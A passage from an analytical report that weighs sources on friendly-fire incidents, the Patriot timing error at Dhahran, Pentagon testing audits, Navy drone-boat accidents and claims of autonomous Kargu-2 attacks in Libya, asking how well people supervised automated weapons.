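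The first jet had been refuelling other aircraft and was coming in to land. Its crew saw a missile leave the Gettysburg and assumed that the target was a drone, until the missile reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. WVTF (2025), a Virginia public radio station, reported an interval of 92 seconds before the second shot. The crew of the second jet had seen the explosion, and they lit their afterburners when the new missile turned towards them. The pilot was ready to eject but waited when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. The cruiser nearly fired at a third jet before somebody on board yelled "abort", according to WHRO (2025), another Virginia public broadcaster.

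Accounts of the second missile differ. According to an Associated Press story in The Durango Herald, the ship stopped it, but the aircrew said it ran out of fuel and missed. The aircrew are better witnesses to the missile's flight, but they could not see the cruiser's consoles, so their testimony does not rule out an attempt by the ship's crew to stop it. The difference matters for judging the supervision, because if the ship's crew could stop a missile in flight, they had a chance to correct their mistake after firing.

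### Faults the watch did not know about

The Gettysburg's crew should have been able to identify the jets as friendly using IFF and Link 16, a data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions and identities. Investigators found that Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" on the cruiser for weeks, and on the night itself it went down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. IFF also had intermittent faults. Sometimes the screen showed old replies or left out replies in Mode 5, an encrypted military mode, and sometimes the system failed to match replies to the tracks on the network that pools radar data from several ships.

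Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports an average of 11 identification breakdowns a day, but it attributes this only to "one account of the report", so the figure warrants caution. The article puts the shots at 11:25 p.m. local time, while Air Force Times puts them at 11:25 p.m. Zulu (Greenwich time), which is about three hours behind Red Sea time.

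Several sailors told investigators that the Gettysburg's IFF often failed, but those on watch at the time did not know it was failing. Their ignorance probably did more harm than the fault itself, because a crew that knows its IFF is broken will look for other ways to identify aircraft. A missing reply is weak evidence at best that an aircraft is hostile, and it is no evidence at all when the ship's own IFF is broken. The investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. In the Tornado accident, the fault was probably in the aircraft, where the Patriot crew could not have found it. The Gettysburg's fault was in the ship's own equipment and had recurred for weeks without anybody properly reporting it up the chain of command.

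Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet and that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis deficiencies. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting. If many of them had the same fault and only one shot down a friendly jet, the fault alone is a poor explanation, and the conditions on that ship need a closer look. This comparison is rough because nobody has published how often other crews nearly made the same mistake.

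In a passage that The War Zone quotes, the investigators cite the "deficient condition" of the ship's IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances behind their verdict on the captain. That is hard to reconcile with The Aviationist's report that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, although the same article lists the IFF and radar malfunctions.

### Seven days out of forty-five

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group whose air defence it commanded, and had returned to the Red Sea three days before the shootdown. The two ships had deployed together in September but spent nearly 60 per cent of their time at sea apart.

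They had not trained together much before that either. The Navy had cut a planned ten-day exercise for the whole group to two days because the East Coast was short of tankers to refuel the ships. A strike group official told investigators that they could only tick off one item and move on to the next, and never had the chance to find out that something did not work and try something else.

The cruiser also took no part in planning the strikes on Yemen. The air wing circulated an air-defence plan that the group's air and missile defence commander had not fully approved, and some units never received it. Members of the watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or how the Houthis might respond. A crew that knows the return plan has some protection against an IFF failure, because it knows when and from which direction to expect friendly jets. The Gettysburg's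 crew did not have a good understanding of the plan when it lacked electronic identification.

Fatigue may have made matters worse, as WHRO reported that some of the watch had been on duty for more than nine hours. The ship had recently been refitted and, according to American Homefront Project's *Details remain murky on why a Navy cruiser launched a missile* (2025), was the first to emerge from a controversial modernisation programme that had taken years. It is unclear whether the refit contributed to the faults.

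### Who could have stopped the firing

The published findings treat the shots as the decision of Hodges, who was in the loop. His watch team should have corrected him. The Navy calls this "forceful backup", meaning that a subordinate keeps speaking up when a superior is getting something wrong. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the causes. There was confusion aboard about what the ship was shooting at, and some people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

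The first person outside the cruiser known to have noticed the error was the strike group's legal officer. At 11:25, the minute of the first shot, the officer saw friendly markings on a contact that others had identified as a cruise missile. Someone then said over a radio circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Commanders saw the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire. The battle watch captain, the officer supervising the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report.

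Those five minutes, the most striking detail in the investigation, probably explain less than they seem to, because the first missile was already on its way when the report came in. An immediate order would have had at most a minute and a half to prevent the second launch, on a ship where people were already missing such calls. It might well have helped the third crew, who were saved by a shout instead. That shout shows that the Gettysburg's crew could halt an engagement once somebody recognised the target. Before the first two shots, they lacked the right information, or somebody willing to press it on the captain.

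Officers higher in the chain of command had chances to prevent the accident well before that night. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who signed off on the investigation, wrote that as fleet commander he had failed to assess the growing risk from the strike group's equipment and level of training. He had little to gain from admitting this, which makes his statement more credible than most in an official report. It also places part of the failure weeks earlier, with people who had time to ground the jets, fix the IFF or keep the ships together.

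### Why the investigators called it avoidable

The investigators concluded that the decision to fire was wrong given the "totality of information available" to Hodges. They found that he had lost awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes them as calling the decision "neither reasonable nor prudent". Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’* gives the same wording and adds that action "at multiple levels" could have prevented the engagement. The War Zone prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", probably by mistake.

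The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges on everything he could have known, and added that he had been able to understand and reduce the faults in both his equipment and his watch team. This was a stricter standard than Admiral Fogarty applied in the Vincennes inquiry, where he judged Captain Rogers on what the crew had told him. Hodges might have been cleared under Fogarty's standard, since he too acted on a false report from his own ship. Rogers would have been much harder to clear under the newer standard, because his consoles showed the airliner climbing. The verdicts of these inquiries therefore partly reflect the standards they applied.

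The newer standard is better for judging supervision. A supervisor's job is to check the information he is given, so it makes little sense to excuse him because that information was wrong. The standard is also hard on a captain whose superiors had sent him into combat with faulty equipment and two days of group training. The investigators acknowledged that earlier decisions beyond his control had constrained him.

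Breaking Defense and The Durango Herald reported that investigators faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. This may have been automation bias. The crew seem to have taken the absence of a friendly marking as a sign that the jets were not friendly, when it actually reflected a problem with the IFF. But the public version of the investigation does not make clear what contrary evidence the watch team had. The legal officer's screen suggests that the correct identification was available somewhere in the group. False information and poor preparation are much better established as causes than automation bias.

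### What the public learned, and when

The first official statement, issued by US Central Command on 22 December, got the basic facts right. It described "an apparent case of friendly fire" and named the Gettysburg, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The command confirmed the near miss on the second jet two days later, after a Fox News story, according to California Insider. Almost a year later, the investigation revealed that a third jet had been targeted.

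Early reports gave a much weaker account of the cause. The radar and radio links between ships in the battle group had been failing for weeks. Fortune (2024), reporting on the first day, assumed that the links were working, as the crew had, and so found the mistake puzzling.

A post on X, apparently by the pilot of the first jet, described the launch and the ejection. AVweb's *Super Hornet Pilot Recounts Friendly Fire Incident* covered the post and warned that the Navy had not verified it. Investigators later verified social media posts about the shootdown and republished the pilot's account in their report. They found that the aircrew were upset that nobody seemed to be fixing the problem or being held accountable for it. The pilot was a good source on what he saw from the cockpit, but he had no way of knowing what the cruiser's screens showed.

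The Navy's press summary lists three causes: a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion in the group. It mentions no equipment fault, so someone who read only the summary would conclude that people had failed to use a working system. The investigation report and the press briefing make clear that the system was not working properly on this ship or on others.

The Navy also withheld the names of those involved and any punishments. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior officer told reporters. Hodges had left the ship in January 2025, but the public report does not name him. Outsiders lose little when a junior sailor's name is kept private, but without the redacted conclusions nobody outside the Navy can check how the investigators weighed a broken IFF against a captain's judgement.

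### A South African gun with a mechanical fault

In October 2007 a 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The official explanation was that a small pin had sheared in the gun's mechanism, and the barrels swung round and fired along the line of neighbouring guns. Some early reports had described the gun, which could operate under computer control, as a robot that had run amok.

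If that explanation is right, the burst itself was not a failure of human control, because no software picked the soldiers as targets and nobody could have reacted before the gun finished firing. The case involving the snapped missile fin was similar in that respect.

In preparing for the exercise, people decided how to maintain the gun, where to put the crews, and whether to rely on the gun's own mechanism to keep the barrels pointing down the range. If they knew that a fault could swing the barrels towards the other guns, and a solid stop or a different layout would have prevented the deaths, then the accident was a failure of preparation. If no reasonable inspection would have found the defect, it was an engineering accident. Either way, it is poor evidence about autonomous weapons choosing the wrong target, although early reports presented it as such a case.

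A technical fault can also prevent an accident. Business Insider reported that in February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, but the missiles never reached it because the ship's radar malfunctioned. The incident would not appear in a list of accidents because nobody was hurt and no aircraft was lost, but the human mistake was much like the one made aboard the Gettysburg.

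### Two official accounts of flight 752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air-defence units were expecting retaliation. Iranian officials blamed a technical fault in the aircraft for three days before admitting that the Revolutionary Guards had fired on it by mistake.

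In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators traced the misidentification to a mobile missile launcher that its crew had failed to realign with north after moving it. The resulting error of more than 100 degrees made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to be approaching the capital. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the required approval. A second missile followed within about half a minute.

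Canada, which had lost dozens of citizens and residents, published its own forensic review that June. The Canadian team had no access to the launcher or its crew and worked from Iran's statements, intelligence and open sources. It found no evidence that the shootdown was premeditated, and thought that the operator had probably decided to fire on his own. The two governments largely agree on these points, and their agreement carries some weight because the Canadians distrusted Iran's account, which they criticised as misleading and superficial. They put much of the blame on senior Iranian officials who had kept the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an attack.

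The Canadian criticism is persuasive even if every technical detail in the Iranian report is true. A misaligned launcher explains why the aircraft seemed to come from the wrong direction, but not why an operator who knew he was near a busy airport ignored the other signs of an airliner, or why one man could fire after failing to reach his command. Iran's report gives more detail on the sequence of events than Canada's because only Iran could examine the unit. The Iranian report, which a civil aviation board wrote about a weapon belonging to the Revolutionary Guards, is weakest where the evidence would lead to senior commanders.

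Iran disclosed a fairly specific chain of errors by the crew but said little about decisions made above them. The US Navy disclosed failures up to the fleet commander but withheld many of its conclusions. Canada could publicly question Iran's reasoning but could not test the physical evidence behind it. No outside government has publicly questioned the US Navy's reasoning about the Gettysburg incident, in which the aircraft, the ship and the victims all belonged to that navy.

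### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

According to press accounts of preliminary findings, a Kuwaiti fighter pilot shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait in March 2026. Early commentators had suspected Patriot batteries and automated weapons.

A weapon's record is evidence only that it could have been responsible for an accident. Suspecting Patriot at first was understandable, because it had shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 and Kuwait has Patriot batteries. But when commentators blame a weapon because of its record before anyone has examined the evidence, and others then add the new case to that record, the weapon's reputation gets worse without any new information.

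If the later accounts are right, the case does not belong in a count of failures to supervise automated air defences, because a pilot who picks out an aircraft and fires at it is making the attack himself. It would still be friendly fire, and some of the questions from the Gettysburg incident would still need answers, such as whether his IFF worked, what ground controllers told him and whether he knew that American jets were in the area.

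The attribution to the pilot is better supported than the early commentary because it reportedly comes from people who have looked at the evidence. But it is still a press account of preliminary findings, which may change, and readers cannot see the underlying radar recordings or radio traffic. The aircraft were American and the pilot was Kuwaiti, so both governments have an interest in the result, and a full account would need records from both.

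## Audits and test reports

Auditors check whether a safeguard, such as a testing rule or a training requirement, exists and works. Unlike accident investigators, who start from a particular harm and work back to its causes, auditors can find a weakness before a weapon has hurt anyone. But they mostly study an organisation's rules, staffing and records, so they seldom learn what a crew knew at the moment of firing.

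The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) conducts audits for Congress. Unlike the admirals who investigated the Vincennes and the Gettysburg, it is independent of the Pentagon, though it relies on the Pentagon for documents and interviews. Its 1992 report on a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia is part audit and part accident inquiry, because Congress requested it after 28 soldiers died.

### The clock at Dhahran

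On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran. Alpha Battery, the Patriot unit protecting the air base there, never engaged it. The chairman of a House subcommittee asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, whether software was to blame. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

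Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next look and sets a search window, called the range gate, around that position. It discards everything outside the window. If the object appears inside, the computer confirms it as a Scud and the battery can fire. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time since the last detection, so an error in the time puts the window in the wrong place.

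The clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. Binary cannot express 0.1 exactly, just as decimals cannot express one third, and the computer's 24-bit registers held a value that was slightly too small. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a July 1992 article by the computer scientist Robert Skeel, put the shortfall at one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error grew steadily with running time. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, it was 360,000 ÷ 2²⁰, or about 0.34 seconds.

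GAO calculated how far this moved the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the window had shifted by half, which happened after about 20 hours of operation. Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. The distances in the table assume a missile travelling at about 2,000 metres a second. Elsewhere in the report, GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles an hour (about 1,680 metres a second), which would make the final shift closer to 575 metres. At either speed, the window was off by several times the distance at which tracking failed.

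Skeel noticed a gap in this explanation. To track a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses. If both clock readings are too small by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. Over a ten-second interval, the remaining error would be only about a hundred-thousandth of a second, in which a Scud travels roughly two centimetres.

According to Skeel, the old rounding error in Patriot's software was almost harmless until programmers partly fixed it. When they adapted Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, they added a more accurate routine for converting the clock time. About half a dozen places in the program needed it, and they missed some of them. The computer then subtracted an inaccurate reading from an accurate one, so the error that had built up since the battery was last switched on no longer cancelled out. Skeel does not name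 his source for this, but his account explains why the error stopped cancelling out, which GAO's does not, and the two accounts agree on the size of the error.

### A warning without a number

On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. The Americans had little data of their own because Patriot had no built-in recorder, and US commanders had decided against portable ones for fear that they might shut the system down.

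Army officials did not work out that a shift of 20 per cent in eight hours means a shift of 50 per cent in 20 hours. They considered the Israeli experience unusual and assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a stretch. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February.

In a message on 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that very long run times could shift the range gate and told them that new software was on its way, but it did not specify how long was too long. Officials told GAO that they had thought more detailed guidance unnecessary because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Alpha Battery must have begun its last run at about the time the message went out. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the Scud attack, because the Army had needed time to arrange air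 and ground transport.

Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. But a crew expecting missiles has good reason not to restart without an order, and the message didn't tell them to restart or give an interval. An order to restart every eight hours would probably have kept the battery able to track Scuds. The failure was therefore one of information and preparation. GAO describes nothing on the crew's screens that contradicted the system, so there is no sign of automation bias.

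GAO staff examined the tracking and engagement programs, checked individual machine instructions, repeated the key calculations behind the Army's correction and took part in a simulation. GAO's account of its methods lists interviews with officials in Huntsville and Washington, but none with the Dhahran crew. The 687-metre figure is a calculation because US batteries had made no recordings. GAO did not discuss what the other five Patriot batteries around Dhahran were doing.

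Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. The report explains convincingly why Alpha Battery did not fire, but a battery with an accurate clock might have fired and missed.

### Fewer testers at the Pentagon

Patriot underwent an endurance test after the Gulf War. A long enough test before the war might have exposed the timing drift. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, established in 1983, is responsible for pressing for such tests, among other duties. In an operational test, the people who will use a weapon operate it under conditions as realistic as the testers can manage. This is probably the best chance before fielding to learn that a crew cannot understand a display or cannot stop an engagement in time.

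In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the office to drop any work that the law did not require. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. A Senate report on the fiscal 2026 defence authorisation bill called for a GAO review of the reorganisation, which ran from January to June 2026. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, draws on staffing data from before and after the order, interviews with officials, and documents from the research institute that supplies the office with analysts. The Pentagon gave technical comments on a draft.

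By January 2026 the office was back to 45 posts. The recovery was uneven. The cyber programme had nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare unit had five of its original 19. GAO's figures for the surviving units account for only 89 of the office's posts in May 2025. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the reorganisation abolished two directorates, and most of the other 37 posts probably belonged to them. One handled missile defence, among other things, and the other emerging technologies. Both subjects bear on autonomous weapons, although other units may have taken over some of the work.

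The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. The office removed some programmes because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight.

The figure for fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps in buying a weapon, is more worrying. Defense News reported that in February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of about 110 of them, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 specifically to oversee more. Its staff warned that the armed services could use such programmes to avoid legally required testing. They also told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee than before, sometimes in unfamiliar fields, and that the office was short of expertise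 in electronic warfare. That shortage matters because a supervisor cannot stop a weapon if jamming cuts the radio link.

Hegseth defended this trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are safer getting an imperfect weapon now than waiting for a perfect one. The Dhahran case gives some support to both sides. The Army's programmers changed Patriot's software six times during the conflict, and according to Skeel, one hurried change created the fault. But the correction took ten days to reach the battery that needed it, and faster delivery would have helped.

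GAO found a risk that weapons could reach troops with undetected defects, but did not identify one that had. It made no formal recommendations, but asked Congress to consider whether the law should require oversight of fast-track programmes. Congress had ordered the test office to report on the effects of the reorganisation, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline. In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published a letter following up on GAO's review.

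### Rules, staff and purchasing

*Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (Military.com, 2025) describes an earlier GAO audit, from December 2025, of the Pentagon's testing policies. The auditors compared the policies with what they considered best practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly as a design changes, and getting regular feedback from users. They found that the policies fell short, and they made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one, but GAO stood by all 13.

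User feedback is directly relevant to supervision. If sailors had used the Vincennes's identification console in realistic exercises before 1988, and someone had recorded their complaints, they might have drawn attention to how easily the console could mislead them.

According to FEDweek, GAO also found that the Pentagon had not assigned anyone to define and identify its AI workforce, which the department relies on for tasks that include operating lethal autonomous weapons. Without a list of these people, the department will struggle to show that it has trained them all. *GAO Says Navy Structure Slows Autonomous Systems Push* (Briseño, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GAO urged the Navy to reorganise its research and development to prepare for conflicts that involve robotic and autonomous weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) covers how federal agencies buy AI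 and what they should learn from earlier purchases. Neither the Navy report nor this one is mainly about supervision.

None of these audits examined how people supervised an autonomous weapon or a decision-support system in combat. The Dhahran report comes closest, but it covers the software and the Army's warnings, not the crew's decisions. To examine supervision, an auditor would need console logs from real engagements, including uneventful ones, and armed forces normally keep those secret. The Pentagon's Inspector General works inside the department and would be well placed to get them, and a national audit office elsewhere could ask its own defence ministry. Either may have already done such work that is classified or little known.

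### The House of Lords inquiry

The British Parliament produced its first detailed study of AI in weapons in 2023. A House of Lords committee under Lord Lisvane worked on it from February to November. UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* (2023) lists the committee's visits to Scotland and Cambridge. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, reported that the committee had found a gap between the Ministry of Defence's promises and reality.

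The ministry gave evidence in public and briefed the committee privately. This was good access for a parliamentary inquiry, but only to officials and their explanations. The resulting report assesses policy and is poor evidence on whether any particular British weapon is under adequate control.

The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (February 2024) reprints the committee's recommendations with a reply to each. The sharpest disagreement was over definitions. The Lords wanted the government to define a fully autonomous weapon much as the US does in Directive 3000.09, but limited to lethal force. The government refused to adopt any definition. It said campaigners would treat an official one as the starting point for a ban, and that the Lords' version would cover weapons capable of autonomy even if their users always kept it switched off.

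The second objection is partly right, because a locked function is less dangerous than an active one. But without a definition nobody can list the autonomous weapons, and without that list an auditor cannot check whether each one has trained operators and a tested way to stop it. The drone-boat accidents of 2025 also show that a locked function can be unlocked by mistake.

The committee and the government mostly agreed on training. The committee wanted operators to know a system's limits and have the confidence to override it, roughly the opposite of how Patriot operators were trained in 2003. The government accepted this, reasonably adding that operators do not need a software engineer's knowledge, and said it was exploring a licensing scheme for military AI operators. Somebody would still have to inspect the courses and the crews to find out whether the ministry has kept this commitment.

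The Lords also asked the ministry for proof that it could carry out legal reviews of weapons that keep learning after deployment, and for thresholds for when a new review is due. The ministry replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, but it gave no measurable threshold. The Patriot changes of 1991 suggest that this can be hard to judge, since a more accurate clock routine would have looked like a small improvement.

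The Lords committee criticised the ministry most harshly for its lack of openness. The ministry had described transparency and challenge as central to its approach, but the committee wrote that it had "not found this yet to be the case". The government conceded that it had more to do and promised to publish the minutes of its AI ethics panel, which had met six times since 2021. It gave no figure for its spending on military AI because, it said, AI is usually one component of a larger system.

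These criticisms deserve more weight because the committee's members had little reason to exaggerate the ministry's faults. Drone Wars UK complained in *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) that they all came from the core of the political and security establishment and that their conclusions were hardly radical. When the Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, a defence minister, the Earl of Minto, said that the government had agreed with the advice to proceed with caution (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The committee has no current inquiries, according to UK Parliament, so it is not itself checking what the ministry did next.

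### Drone boats off California

On 23 June 2025, a small boat was towing a US Navy drone boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the drone started its engine, overtook the towboat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain out of the water, and he declined medical attention.

The fullest account is a passage in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reproduced in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026). The Navy was testing control software from two companies on a type of drone boat called the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft. The crews were supposed to leave the software off until the boats were well out to sea, and a safety lock enforced this. An operator on the dock accidentally released the lock by sending a message, and the boat went into autonomous mode. In that mode it had to stay 80 metres away from other objects, which it could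 not do while tied to a towboat. This probably explains why it sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side.

The captain could not take control of the drone. After he fell into the water, it turned and came towards him, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third boat picked the man up, ending the incident within three minutes.

This was a failure to supervise a machine, though not a weapon, because the programme had not yet put live ammunition on its unmanned boats. The person with access to the controls had caused the problem, and the person in danger saw it immediately but had no means to stop it. Consistent with this, the engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display clearly which mode they were in.

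DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* first reported the accident about a week later, citing unnamed sources. A Navy spokesperson confirmed the capsizing and attributed it to "an inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it. In August a person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed. Manson describes a safety investigation that attributed the accident to the operator's slip. L3Harris, whose software was running the boat, pointed out that the operator was not its employee. These accounts can all be true, since somebody sent the wrong message and the system accepted it.

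Reuters also revealed a second accident, in July. A drone boat stalled during a Navy test, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat hit its side at speed, rode up over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. Reuters obtained videos, which two sources verified. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. Two people told Reuters that the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million.

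A third case comes from a routine Navy follow-up report. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown* quotes a November 2025 Wall Street Journal account of a test after which personnel spent the night towing drone boats to shore. The boats were using software from Anduril, a defence start-up. In the follow-up report, four sailors accused the company of misguiding the military and warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software settings were corrected at once. The Navy said the exercise had been handled safely. The report is strong evidence of what the sailors believed, because they wrote it for their own service and had no obvious reason to expect publicity, but it does not establish whether they were right about the cause.

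### From the test range to combat

The June accident, though only a single test, proved that one mistaken message could release the lock and that the nearest person could do nothing about it. The cause was easier to find than it would have been in combat, because the witnesses survived and engineers could examine the boat afterwards.

It is much harder to estimate from such tests how often a weapon will fail in use. In a California harbour, no enemy is jamming the radio link or sending decoys, and the operators have not been on watch for nine hours under missile attack. Some dangers in a test are also absent in combat, where there may be no towboat tied to the drone. Engineers often push equipment until it breaks, so a high failure rate in tests may reflect thorough testing.

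A successful test can also mislead. Patriot's designers expected a battery to run for only a few hours in one place, and the Army did not imagine that anyone would leave one running for four days. After one hour the range gate was off by only seven metres, so a test lasting a few hours would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Directive 3000.09 calls for realistic testing, but testers can only include conditions that somebody has thought of.

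Manufacturers often answer reports of failed tests by citing successful ones. When Reuters documented failures of Anduril's drones, a company spokesperson called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and said that its Altius drone had flown for more than 2,000 hours. The objection is fair in principle, because a few failures mean little unless we know how many times the drones were used. But the company gave no results for those hours, and Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Even that number would describe only the drone's reliability, not how well people supervised it. To measure supervision, testers would have to record how often operators noticed a problem, how long that took, and whether they could still stop it.

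## Drone wreckage and reports of attacks without an operator

In March 2021 a United Nations panel described attacks in Libya with drones that could strike without a data link to an operator. Commentators soon asked whether machines had begun killing people on their own. Investigators of the Vincennes and Gettysburg shootdowns had recorded data and a crew to question, but outsiders studying small attack drones usually have to work from wreckage or someone's account, and it is hard to tell from either whether a person chose the target.

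### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition with four rotors. Its maker, the state-owned company STM, offers it with manual and autonomous modes. Turkey supplied it to Libya's Government of National Accord, whose forces broke out of Tripoli in spring 2020 and drove back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar.

The claim of autonomous attacks rests on a few sentences in the UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a 548-page document largely about breaches of an arms embargo. According to the Panel, unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Panel added that the autonomous weapons had been programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

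The "or" leaves open which kind of drone made any particular attack. The remark about connectivity describes how the drones had been set up, and a drone that can work without a link may still be using one. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for an autonomous strike. Its phrase "significant casualties" referred to Pantsir air-defence systems. James Vincent of The Verge, a technology news site, took it to refer to casualties among Haftar's forces in an article that Rešlová reprints as teaching material in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

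The source of the Panel's information is also unclear. Trimble (2021) reported in *UN*, an Aviation Week article, that a footnote attributes the claim to a single confidential source. The footnote comes at the end of the paragraph, after a sentence about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so it may cover only that sentence. The Panel's job was to establish who had broken the embargo, and its list of violations records Turkey's transfer of the Kargu-2, which it identified on 27 May 2020. To do this, it had to show that the drone was in Libya and had come from Turkey, but it had much less reason to find out which mode the operators had used.

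The passage went almost unnoticed until late May 2021, when the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists published an article about it. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zak Kallenborn and David Hambling with the first reports. Kallenborn told The Verge that the Panel's text "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said that "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute any casualty to one weapon. McDonald's reading is closer to the text, but the campaign group Stop Killer Robots treated autonomous use as established in its *Response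 to report of killer robots in Libya*.

The Turkish side denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked without an operator. STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator presses a button to attack, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said that the armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order, although TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* also quotes him as saying that the capability was technically possible. In Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021), anonymous Turkish military sources confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times, and said that the drones flew themselves to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike.

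All of these people had an interest in denying the claim, but their account is compatible with the Panel's wording. It fits less well with STM's advertising. Trimble reported that the company's website described the drone as using artificial intelligence to identify a target in autonomous mode, and The Verge quoted STM as listing "vehicle, person etc." among the targets. STM can deny that anyone used this mode in Libya without contradicting its advertising. It would be harder to deny that the mode existed, but the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* suggests that STM did so.

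Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, thought the debate over the first death was a distraction. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he asked instead whether the drone could recognise a soldier who was wounded or surrendering, whom it is illegal to attack. He argued that commanders can lawfully use such a weapon unsupervised if they restrict it to suitable places and conditions. He also pointed out that the Panel reported no case of a Kargu-2 hitting a civilian or a surrendering soldier. Even if the drones did attack autonomously, the Libyan case is not a documented control failure, because nobody has identified any harm that human supervision is meant to prevent.

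Kallenborn explained that the dispute would be hard to settle from outside because a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode "will look exactly like" one under manual control. After the Zaporizhzhia strike five years later, Ukrainian investigators were able to examine the drones' computers.

### A petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

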